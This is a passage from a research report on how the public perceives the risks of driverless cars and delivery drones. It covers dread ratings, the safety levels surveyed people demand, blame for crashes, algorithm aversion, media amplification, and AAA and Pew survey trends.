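For all four people, the danger is immediate and new, and most of them probably know little about it. The remaining trait, gut-level dread, can't be worked out from a description of the machine, so someone has to ask them about it.

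The 2013 weights give a rough estimate of the driverless car's dread score. The ordinary car scores 0.3. If a driverless car's passenger has as little control as an airline passenger, and the car seems as new as nuclear power, the newest hazard on the list, the score rises to about 1.0, compared with 2.0 for commercial aviation. Around two-thirds of the rise comes from the loss of control.

However, only people who would otherwise have driven lose that control. For pedestrians and taxi passengers, who never had it, the only change is that the car is new, which adds about 0.2. The theory therefore predicts that automation will bother drivers more than it bothers pedestrians, which one would not guess from Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks.

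A drone is different because it adds a danger overhead where there was none. Suppose a resident rates it as being as involuntary and new as nuclear power, as hard to control as an airliner, about as likely as a bicycle to kill many people at once, and average on everything else. Its dread score would be about 0.9. For a customer who chooses the service as freely as people choose to swim, the score would be about 0.2. Both scores are far below nuclear power's 2.9.

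These scores are illustrations, and the missing trait, gut-level dread, could change them considerably, since each extra point on its seven-point scale adds 0.3. The theory is also partly circular if researchers must measure how much people dread a machine before they can predict how much people will dread it.

Being run by a computer isn't one of the nine traits either. Some people may prefer a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Psychologists call this preference algorithm aversion, and the map wouldn't show it.

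### How the predictions hold up

The evidence on drivers and pedestrians is mixed. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favorably than regular drivers did. That fits the prediction, but people who walk and cycle may differ from drivers in other ways, such as having more reason to resent human driving.

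Respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey and to a YouGov survey in May 2026 were about as wary of meeting a driverless car on foot as of riding in one. If losing control were the main reason for the fear, the difference between the two should be larger. Automated trains fit the loss-of-control theory better, because passengers never controlled a train and most Londoners would be comfortable on one that drives itself. However, that comfort may also come from the fact that trains run on rails.

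The best-known test for drones is *Risk perception and the public acceptance of drones* (Clothier, Greer and colleagues, 2015), which used two surveys of the Australian public. Respondents generally didn't consider drones especially unsafe, threatening or beneficial, and they saw the risk as comparable to that of aircraft with a pilot on board. Calling drones by a different name hardly changed the responses. When asked about their concerns, people most often mentioned their own lack of knowledge, followed by privacy, military use and misuse such as terrorism.

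The respondents' neutrality toward drones suggests that unfamiliar machines aren't automatically frightening. This fits the 2013 ratings, in which many poorly understood hazards caused little worry. Clothier and colleagues interpret the neutrality as a sign that Australians hadn't yet formed an opinion, and they expected views to change as people learned more. That seems right, since few respondents could have had a delivery drone fly over their garden in 2015. The study doesn't show how they would feel after 200 such flights.

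*A drone by any other name* (2018), an American experiment, also found that terminology didn't affect support for drones. The purpose of the flight, the trustworthiness of the user and the framing of the message did. Companies therefore probably won't win people over by calling drones "uncrewed aircraft".

Purpose and trust also mattered to the acceptance of drones in a 2021 survey of 395 Sydney residents, reported in *Public Acceptance of Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Operations in Sydney Harbour* (2025). Of three uses of drones over the harbor, environmental monitoring by the government got the most support, followed by commercial filming and then recreational flying. Trust in the pilot was the strongest predictor of acceptance, and privacy mattered significantly more than the risk of a collision or of a drone hitting someone on the ground.

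A theory based on the traits of hazards doesn't easily explain why acceptance differed. In all three cases, residents are under a drone that they didn't choose and can't control, so most of the nine ratings should be similar. Part of the reason for the difference is surely that people weigh benefits, and they may also expect a government operator to fly more carefully than a hobbyist. These drones had human pilots, so the study doesn't show whether people would trust the company, the software or the regulator when a delivery drone flies itself.

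Familiarity seemed to ease concerns about drones in a public dialogue for the UK government. Participants who saw drones up close and met their operators were reassured about safety features and the permissions process. They had also just heard about useful applications, so it's hard to say how much of the reassurance came from familiarity. Under the affect heuristic, learning about the benefits could have been enough to reassure them.

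Most recent work on AI and driving groups people into types instead of rating hazards on traits. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults by their answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew survey. They classed 43% as "concerned pragmatists," 29% as being in "extreme alarm," 18% as "moderate skeptics" and 11% as "ambivalent."

The more a group worried about AI, the more seriously it rated local driving problems such as speeding and drunk driving. That pattern did not hold when people compared AI with human drivers. Rafe and colleagues found that trust mattered more than the level of concern in that comparison, so a person can evidently be very worried about AI in general and still think it drives better than humans do.

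In a separate analysis of the same Pew survey, Rafe and Das asked whether bad human driving makes people more open to machines. People who were more concerned about local driving had slightly more favorable views of AI's driving ability than others with the same general attitude to AI. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI overall, so the net effect was close to zero. Pew asked all these questions in one survey, so the analysis can't establish which attitude came first.

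Research on this subject is still thin. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which only 10 were about autonomous vehicles.

### Averages, individuals and cultural values

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the two-factor map seems to explain far more than it does because researchers average everyone's ratings before analyzing them. In his work, the usual traits explained only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk judgments.

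Both results can be true. Suppose 20% of the variation in one person's ratings follows a pattern that everyone shares, and the other 80% is peculiar to that person. Averaging the ratings of 75 people leaves the shared variation unchanged but divides the peculiar variation by 75, from 80 parts to about 1.1. The shared pattern then accounts for 20 of the remaining 21.1 parts, or 95%.

Respondents disagreed a lot. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, the 2013 group scored 0.37 on perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that averaging the data hides this variation and probably exaggerates how consistent any one person is. They also had some people judge risks and others judge benefits. They found no relationship between the two, but this design couldn't have detected the affect heuristic, which operates within one person's mind.

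The main reply is that the method was meant to compare hazards, not people. Averages are the right tool for asking why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than bicycles. Fox-Glassman and Weber defend their broad look at many hazards on similar grounds. Their results also give some reason to believe the shared pattern is real. The ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk was much the same in 2013 as in 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), even though the respondents were a very different group.

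This reply works, but it means the map can't explain why one person in San Francisco takes a Waymo to work while the person next door wants Waymos banned. The map may still help to explain why driverless cars make more people uneasy than driverless trains do.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that cultural values account for many differences in which hazards people fear. He built on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people fear the hazards that threaten their preferred way of organizing society. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and his colleagues found little difference between the views of cultural groups that had received no information. After reading the same balanced information, people who valued hierarchy and individual enterprise became more favorable to the technology, while people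 who valued equality and community became less favorable.

If opinions about drones followed that pattern, the neutral Australians' views would shift in different directions as they learned more. Publishing better accident figures could even widen the disagreement.

Sjöberg also objected to the cultural theory, because measures of cultural values explained even less of the variation between individuals than the psychometric traits did. Rafe and colleagues present their four groups as support for the theory because worry about AI and worry about local driving went together. This support is weak, since people who tend to call everything a major problem would produce the same result whatever their values. The link also did not hold for the question comparing AI with human drivers, which was the closest to driverless cars.

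Politics does seem to matter. Several American studies that Rafe and colleagues cite found conservatives less accepting of driverless cars. But in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, the people who warmed to the new technology were those with more hierarchical and individualist values, who in America tend to be conservative. Cultural values may well divide people over autonomous machines, but the theory gives little help in predicting who will accept them.

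## Experiments on the safety people demand and the blame they assign

Hazard ratings can show that people see a driverless car as new and hard to control, but not how safe it would have to be before they accepted it. To find that out, researchers tell some people that a human is driving and others that a machine is, and compare how much risk each group will accept. In other experiments, researchers describe a crash and ask people who deserves the blame. These experiments are about cars, not drones.

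### Four to five times as safe

The claim that driverless cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). The researchers inferred that figure from 499 Chinese respondents' answers to simpler questions, and none of the respondents named it themselves.

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly gave each person one of two questionnaires. One was about cars with human drivers, and the other described a future in which self-driving vehicles do all daily transport. Each person then rated a series of risks, ranging from one road death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million. The researchers counted a risk as accepted if the person answered "easy to accept" or "fully accept," but not "hard to accept" or "never accept."

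In both groups, each tenfold increase in risk lowered acceptance by roughly the same number of percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore fits the answers well:

acceptance = a − b × log₁₀(risk)

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each group's answers. Solving the equation for risk gives the highest risk that any chosen share of people would accept. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 from self-driving ones. By this measure, self-driving cars would have to be about four times as safe as human-driven ones.

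Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, asked 549 South Koreans the same questions and extended the analysis to injuries and property damage. They averaged the ratios over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%.

| Type of harm | Safety demanded in South Korea | Safety demanded in China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 times human drivers | 3.5 times |
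| Injury | 4.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Death | 5.5 times | 4.7 times |

These ratios depend heavily on how much people's acceptance changes with the stated risk. If acceptance of the self-driving car is 13 percentage points lower at every level of risk, and acceptance drops 20 points with each tenfold increase in risk, the car has to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to make up the difference. If acceptance drops 40 points instead, the car only has to be about 2.1 times as safe. The same reluctance therefore leads to a higher safety requirement when people barely distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, and Liu, Wang and Vincent acknowledge that many people struggle with such small numbers. The surveys are good evidence that people were stricter with the self-driving car, but much weaker evidence that the right multiple is four or five rather than two or ten.

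The respondents also wanted human drivers to be safer. Half of the South Koreans would accept a risk from human-driven cars of about 1/8 of their country's actual road death rate, and a risk from self-driving cars of about 1/38. In China, the figures were about 1/90 and 1/376. In this model, a driverless car five times as safe as today's traffic would be about as acceptable as today's traffic, which fewer than half of the respondents found acceptable. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) similarly criticizes the IIHS study, arguing that being safer than human drivers is better than nothing but far too low a standard.

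### Lower trust and stronger fear

Liu, Wang and Vincent also tried to find out why people were stricter with the machine. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that a human was driving and others that the taxi drove itself, but both taxis were exactly as safe as the human average. The students rated their reactions from 1 to 10. The researchers repeated the experiment with 273 South Korean students, adding a question about willingness to ride. They then told another 120 South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as human drivers.

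| Average South Korean rating, 1 to 10 | Human-driven taxi | Self-driving taxi, equally safe | Self-driving taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

When the two taxis were equally safe, lower trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of risk in both countries, but fear did not. People may still be unwilling to ride even if they find the risk tolerable, because both trust and fear helped explain the drop in willingness to ride. Fear accounted for about three times as much of that drop as trust did (1.2 points, compared with 0.4).

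This analysis can't establish that distrust or fear caused the reluctance. The researchers randomly assigned who read about a machine, but not who trusted it, and each student gave all the ratings at once. A student who disliked the whole idea might have given low ratings on everything. A better experiment would increase some randomly chosen people's trust in the car, perhaps by explaining how it brakes, and then test whether they became more willing to ride.

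At five times the human level of safety, the self-driving taxi's ratings for trust, acceptable risk and willingness to ride did not differ significantly from the human-driven taxi's. Liu, Wang and Vincent take this as support for the four-to-five figure. The support is fairly weak because they tested only taxis that were as safe as a human driver or five times as safe, and one twice as safe might have done just as well. Willingness to ride was also about half a point lower than for the human driver. That gap could be real but too small to confirm with 120 participants. These participants were a separate, younger sample with fewer licensed drivers, although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and driving licenses.

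Making the self-driving taxi five times as safe closed less than 40% of the gap in fear between it and the human-driven taxi. People were then about as ready to accept the risk of the self-driving taxi as that of the human-driven one, but they were still more afraid of it.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Most people rate themselves above average as drivers, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. This could make people demand a very safe driverless car, because someone who believes they are much safer than the average driver has no safety reason to let a car drive for them if it is only slightly safer than average.

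For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. They asked 1,745 participants what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. They also asked half of this group how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety the company had measured.

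Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. The odds of accepting such a car were about a tenth as high among people who thought their own driving was at least 10% safer than average as among everyone else.

The 66% figure doesn't by itself prove that most people overrate themselves, because a few bad drivers can raise the average crash rate. If nine drivers have one crash each over some period and a tenth has 11, the average is two, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as average. If everyone drove like those nine, there would be half as many crashes.

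Shariff and his colleagues avoided this problem by asking another 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so about half of the respondents placed themselves in roughly the safest quarter. Many of them must be wrong, however unevenly crashes are distributed among drivers.

In both surveys, people were generally more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine. In the accident-reduction survey, the difference was statistically significant only when the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average. At the lowest levels of safety, slightly more people accepted the machine. Shariff and colleagues suspect that some respondents were enthusiastic about self-driving cars. In the percentile survey, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one would have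 ridden with a human that bad.

If overconfidence makes people demand so much safety from self-driving cars, making them more modest should lower their demands. In May 2018 the researchers recruited 1,925 people online and taught a random half about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one example. The lesson made people more modest, and they put themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who got no lesson. They also became less demanding about human drivers, but they wanted nearly as much safety from a self-driving car as the group without the lesson, and that small difference could easily be chance.

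This is a problem for the theory. People who think highly of their own driving do ask more of driverless cars, but their opinion of their driving may not be the cause. Some may have marked similar points on the scale for both questions. Alternatively, a short lesson about a bias may change how people rank themselves on a form without changing how they feel about giving up control of the car.

Later research gives the theory some support. Rafe and Das describe a national study in which Agarwal and De Freitas (2024) found that people preferred less automation for themselves than for others. The reason was their high opinion of their own driving, not a different opinion of the car.

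### Preferring a human to an equally good machine

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In one experiment, participants could earn money for accurately forecasting how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgment. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen humans do worse.

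If seeing an algorithm make mistakes turns people against it, public acceptance of driverless cars would suffer, since a person who sees one strange mistake on the news may give it more weight than millions of uneventful miles. However, Shariff and colleagues showed their respondents no mistakes and told them that the human and the machine were equally safe, and many still preferred the human. This preference fits the general definition of algorithm aversion, but it is not evidence that seeing errors caused the aversion.

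Later experiments found limits to the aversion. Dietvorst and his colleagues reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Shariff and colleagues cite a review that similarly concluded that people trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over its decisions. Robotaxi passengers can't adjust the car's driving, so these findings offer little encouragement to robotaxi companies.

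Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite preference in 2019. In their experiments, people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates and forecasts when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So people do not dislike algorithms in general. Their reaction seems to depend on the task, on whether they have seen the algorithm fail and on how much control they keep. A bad answer in these forecasting experiments could not injure anyone, so the results may not apply to cars.

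### Who gets the blame for a crash

Several experiments have found that people blame a machine more than a human for the same harm. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found this in both easy and difficult driving situations, with the most blame for errors in easy ones. People seem to expect a machine to handle easy situations correctly, which is reasonable to expect of a human driver too.

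In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants considered dilemmas in which a car must hit either its own occupant or people on the road. They judged a human driver's action as morally better than a self-driving car's identical action, but giving the car humanlike features narrowed the gap. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, trial judges, despite their professional training, also assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident.

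People do not always blame machines more than humans. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, compared blame for a human and a machine in six simulated crash scenarios. The machine got more blame in five of them, but the human got much more in the sixth. Testing only the sixth scenario would have suggested that the public blames humans more.

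Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the human more than the machine when the two shared control of a car and both made a mistake. In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian. The main driver, either the human or the machine, steers, while the other is supposed to monitor and take over if something goes wrong. In some versions both err, because the main driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve away. Participants rated each driver's blame and responsibility for the death from 0 to 100.

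In two of the experiments, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's. The gap was about 11 points when the researchers presented the story as a realistic newspaper article, and less than 3 points when they showed such articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. This last difference was statistically significant, but too small to suggest that the public would let a carmaker off lightly.

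When only the monitor erred, by swerving into a pedestrian the main driver would not have hit, participants mostly blamed the monitor. It made little difference whether the monitor was a human or a machine.

These studies conflict partly because they compare different things. Awad and colleagues asked people to rate a human and a machine in the same car. Most of the studies that found harsher judgments of machines compared a machine driving one car with a human driving another. A machine could easily get less blame than the human supervising it but more than a human who drives alone.

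Awad and colleagues also found that participants blamed the machine less when a human was driving or monitoring it. When a self-driving car with no human driver failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants gave the machine or its maker a rating of about 76. The rating fell to 60 when a human was monitoring the machine, and to 49 when the human was driving and the machine was only the backup. The finding that people judge machines more leniently therefore applies to driver assistance, and possibly to robotaxis with a safety monitor, but not to driverless cars such as Waymo's, which have no human driver to share the blame.

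Differences between the cars studied can't explain all of the disagreement, because studies of partly automated cars also conflict. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports that the automated system and its manufacturer got more of the blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid. Small details in the crash stories could account for this conflict. A driver who was looking at a phone will seem more guilty than one who had half a second to react, and a system that shut itself off will seem worse than one that missed a pedestrian in the dark.

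The 396 participants in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* put little blame for a crash on the user of a fully driverless car and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A regulator that approves driverless cars may therefore expect to share the blame for their crashes, which gives it a reason to be stricter with them than with human drivers.

In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, participants held a taxi's passenger more responsible for a pedestrian's injury when the taxi was driverless than when a person was driving. They expected the robotaxi passenger to have foreseen what might happen, though they didn't think that passenger had more control. Someone who thinks a driverless car is safe might still refuse to ride in one to avoid feeling, or being held, responsible for an accident.

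People may blame a driverless car even when another driver caused the crash. When Julian De Freitas and colleagues described such crashes, participants held the maker of a driverless car more liable than either a human driver in the same position or the maker of that driver's car. The driverless car stood out, so participants were more likely to imagine how it might have avoided the crash than how a human driver might have.

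This matters for Waymo because, as far as anyone knows, other vehicles or drivers started all three of the fatal crashes involving its cars. If the experiments are a good guide, the company will still have lost some public trust because of these crashes. It can be fair to ask whether the car could have done more, since companies advertise machines that see in every direction and never get distracted, but that is a higher standard than people use for human drivers.

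### Have driverless cars met the demand?

These demands are easier to compare with accident records when both are expressed as percentage reductions in crashes. A car four times as safe as human drivers has 75% fewer crashes, and one five times as safe has 80% fewer. Only Waymo's accident record is good enough for this comparison.

| Type of harm | Safety demanded in the Chinese and South Korean surveys | Waymo's measured safety compared with human drivers |
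|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times | About 3.2 times for crashes of all kinds (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 4.0) |
| Injury | 2.4 to 4.0 times | 3.4 to 5.6 times, depending on the human benchmark |
| Death | 4.7 to 5.5 times | Too few crashes to tell |

Waymo has probably met the level of safety people demanded for injuries, and it is close for crashes of all kinds. This doesn't show that Americans are satisfied, because the demands come from people in two other countries who answered questions about hypothetical cars.

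The figure of four to five times originally referred to deaths, and it may be years before anyone can test whether self-driving cars meet that standard. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet five times as safe would have 0.44. Waymo's cars have been in three fatal crashes. Even if they had no more, the company would need nearly 1.8 billion driverless miles before the 95% upper limit on its rate fell to 0.44. By June 2026 it had driven 271 million, too few to show that it is five times as safe as human drivers even if it already is.

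Discomfort could persist even if everyone knew the injury figures. The median American in the accident-reduction survey believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. IIHS found that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. That person would conclude from the IIHS result that a Waymo drives about as well as they already do, and would see no reason to switch.

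Only 7% of Americans told YouGov that a driverless car was safer to ride in than one with an average driver, so most people hardly consider whether Waymo is three or four times as safe as a human driver.

The South Korean experiment suggests another reason. Participants accepted the risk of the very safe self-driving taxi about as readily as the risk of the human-driven one, but they were still more afraid of the self-driving taxi. If fear responds only partly to safety information, surveys about comfort will keep producing negative results after surveys about acceptable risk no longer do.

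Some people also want control for its own sake, or at least want somebody to have it, and a lower crash rate would not satisfy that wish. In the University of Texas at Austin survey by Batur and Pendyala, people who had never ridden in a self-driving car were no more likely to want manual control or community oversight than people who had. Riding was associated with more favorable attitudes on other questions, so it may reassure people about some things without making them more willing to give up control.

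Promises of safety may even make things worse. Shariff and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, the especially strong dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect you. In one experiment, participants awarded higher damages when a smoke alarm started a fire than when a refrigerator did. In another, people chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working but a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants willingly chose the first vaccine, although it was more likely to fail.

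A company that sells its cars as lifesavers could provoke the same reaction when one of them kills somebody. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry may be wrong to emphasize safety so much. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it. Researchers could do so by showing some people an advertisement about safety and others one about convenience, then describing the same fatal crash to everybody.

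### Hypothetical choices and real figures

People probably demand more safety in these experiments than they would insist on in practice. In the online study by Shariff and colleagues, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers. But they also wanted a human Uber or Lyft driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, which by definition about two-thirds of drivers are not. Millions of people ride in these cars every day without knowing anything about the driver's record. The 11-percentage-point difference between human and machine is more believable than either number alone, because any exaggeration should affect both.

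People may also misjudge how they would react to a kind of ride they have never taken. Few Americans had ridden in a driverless car even in the 2026 survey that Bishop reports, and almost nobody had when Shariff and colleagues did their experiments. Liu, Wang and Vincent studied mostly students in their taxi experiments, who may be more open to new technology than older people. Awad and colleagues argue that judgments about blame may carry over to real life better than predictions of one's own behavior, since people who read about a real crash are also judging strangers from a short description. However, those readers would also encounter more emotional details and other people's opinions.

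All of the threshold experiments used hypothetical safety levels, so they can't show how people would react to a real company's record, which people might doubt, misunderstand or forget. A participant asked to imagine a car that is five times as safe has to accept the premise, but could reasonably ask who counted the crashes in Waymo's own figures.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a sample the IIHS findings, including the company's name and the lack of good evidence on deaths, and giving the other half an unrelated text. They would then ask both groups to estimate the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, and to say how comfortable they would be riding and whether they would allow the cars in their town. In the February 2026 Pew survey, 23% of adults were at least somewhat comfortable. With about 1,200 people in each group, the study would have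 an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 28%. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

Studying choices with real consequences would be better still. A ride-hailing app that offers both kinds of car could randomly vary the price and waiting time for the driverless one, and show its safety record to only some customers. If customers who saw the record accepted a longer wait or a higher fare than those who did not, that would show the information mattered to them. The results would apply only to people who already use such apps, and would not cover the pedestrians who share the street with the cars.

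## How announcements, accidents and news coverage move opinion

Only about 5% of Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and delivery drones still serve a small part of the country. Most people therefore know about both through company announcements, news stories and social media. Fear of driverless cars rose after a test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, but it has changed just as much when nothing comparable happened.

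### How a small event becomes a large one

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to events that experts consider minor. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which a signal can grow stronger or weaker each time somebody passes it on. Scientists, regulators, reporters, campaign groups and friends all pass on news about risks, and each changes it a little.

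Suppose a delivery drone hits a garage. A reporter selects which facts to include, mentioning the hole in the roof but not the number of deliveries that went well that day. A reader interprets the story, often by recalling similar ones (the availability heuristic), and judges by her values how much it matters. She talks to her neighbors, who confirm or dispute her interpretation. Then she decides whether to put up with the drones or act, for example by writing to the town council.

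These reactions lead to lost sales, new rules and higher insurance costs. People hear about these effects too, and the damage can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the original event. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of producer. Similarly, one robotaxi company's crash could make people less willing to ride with its competitors.

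The paper names several features of information that can strengthen a reaction. A large volume of coverage can raise fear even if every story is accurate, because it keeps the hazard in people's minds. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Dramatic details and loaded images, such as the mushroom cloud many people associate with nuclear power, also contribute.

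How strongly people react to an event also depends on what they think it means for the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a great deal of alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents are likely.

It is reasonable for an early crash to change opinion more than a later one. Suppose people think a new driverless fleet is equally likely to have 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles, about the same as human drivers, or 10. The fleet then has a fatal crash in its first million miles. The chance of that was about 1% at the lower rate and about 9% at the higher rate, so the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to about 90%. If the fleet had instead driven a billion miles with 10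 fatal crashes, an eleventh would barely change that probability.

The calculation assumes that the crash reflects how the car drives. A crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo provides very little evidence about Waymo's driving, though the experiments on blame suggest that people may still hold it against the company.

The same process can also make the public too calm. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that aroused little concern. Ordinary car crashes may be another example.

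The 1988 paper also rejects the distinction between "true" risk and socially "distorted" risk. That goes too far, because news coverage doesn't change whether a Waymo is more likely than a human driver to hit a pedestrian. But public reactions can change the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of their operation.

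Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and said empirical studies were only beginning. Because the framework allows for reactions that are too strong or too weak, it can account for almost any reaction after the fact. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and concluded that social processes substantially shaped the events' economic and social effects. Amplification also varied systematically with the hazard's characteristics, which suggests that the media can't make just any hazard frightening.

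### Amazon's two announcements

In December 2013, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed a delivery drone on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He predicted 30-minute deliveries within four to five years, according to Fortune. The program aired the night before Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year, and some commentators dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Bezos himself said the hard part was making sure a drone couldn't land on somebody's head.

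In February 2014, Pew Research Center asked Americans about letting personal and commercial drones fly through most of the country's airspace. Of those surveyed, 63% said it would be a change for the worse and 22% said it would be a change for the better. Pew had no earlier answers to compare these with, so the poll can't show how the broadcast affected opinion. The question also covered hobbyists' drones, which raise different concerns.

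The service took much longer than Bezos predicted. Amazon made its first drone deliveries to American homes in late 2022, nine years after the broadcast, and had completed only about 100 by 2023.

On August 19, 2026, Amazon announced that its drones would deliver to nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as before. The drones were then flying from 11 sites, each covering about 175 square miles, and the company named Chicago, Cleveland, Atlanta, Syracuse and Boise as the next metropolitan areas. It said that a drone in flight sounds like a window fan on low, and that a drop-off lasts about 30 seconds and is quieter than an idling delivery truck.

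Press reaction to Amazon's plan to expand drone delivery to 500 US neighborhoods was mixed. Ars Technica's *Amazon aims for delivery drones to reach 500 US neighborhoods* (2026) noted that the expansion could bring the service to tens of millions more people but would test their tolerance for noise. Fortune ran an Associated Press story about the expansion under its own headline, *Amazon drones attack suburbs nationwide as delivery pilot expanded* (Funk, 2026). The same week, a customer watched a drone drop her parcel into her swimming pool. She said she didn't think she would want drone deliveries anymore (Fortune, 2026).

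When a company announces a new machine, it chooses how to present it to people who have never encountered it. If people like the idea of getting medicine in half an hour, the affect heuristic predicts that they will also think delivery drones are safer. But people in Syracuse also learn from an announcement that drones may soon fly over their homes, whether or not they order anything. Their risk from delivery drones would rise from zero, so some new worry is reasonable.

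There is little evidence on which effect is larger. In the 2016 postal survey, people who had heard about drone delivery were more likely to like it, but the survey can't show which came first. Clothier and colleagues' surveys suggest that what a company calls its machines probably matters little.

The pool story and the "attack" headline are single examples, and what some towns did after the announcement is better evidence of organized opposition than of average opinion. A pollster could measure changes in opinion better by surveying people in the cities Amazon has named and in similar cities it hasn't, before and after each launch.

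### AAA's survey and the death in Tempe

AAA, the American motoring organization, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In its first survey, 75% said they would (Automotive Fleet, 2016), and a year later 78% did (Fortune, 2017). The share then fell to 63% in late 2017, and Fortune (2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year earlier.

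On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, so it wasn't driverless in the sense used here. The employee was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

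In AAA's next survey, 73% of drivers were afraid, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

| When AAA published the survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | 75% |
| March 2017 | 78% |
| January 2018 | 63% |
| May 2018 | 73% |
| March 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| March 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. AAA's 2025 survey covered 888 adults and had a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. If the other surveys were about as precise, two results have to differ by roughly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from 63% to 73% is well above that threshold, but the fall from 66% to 61% is below it.

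So fear almost certainly rose between late 2017 and spring 2018. The Tempe death is the obvious explanation, but comparing two dates can't separate its effect from that of everything else that happened between them. AAA blamed recent high-profile accidents, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*. Hawkins points out in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that there had been several crashes, two of them fatal. In the second fatal crash, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla driver in California was killed while using a driver-assistance system. Some respondents may therefore have been reacting to a kind of car that AAA hadn't asked about.

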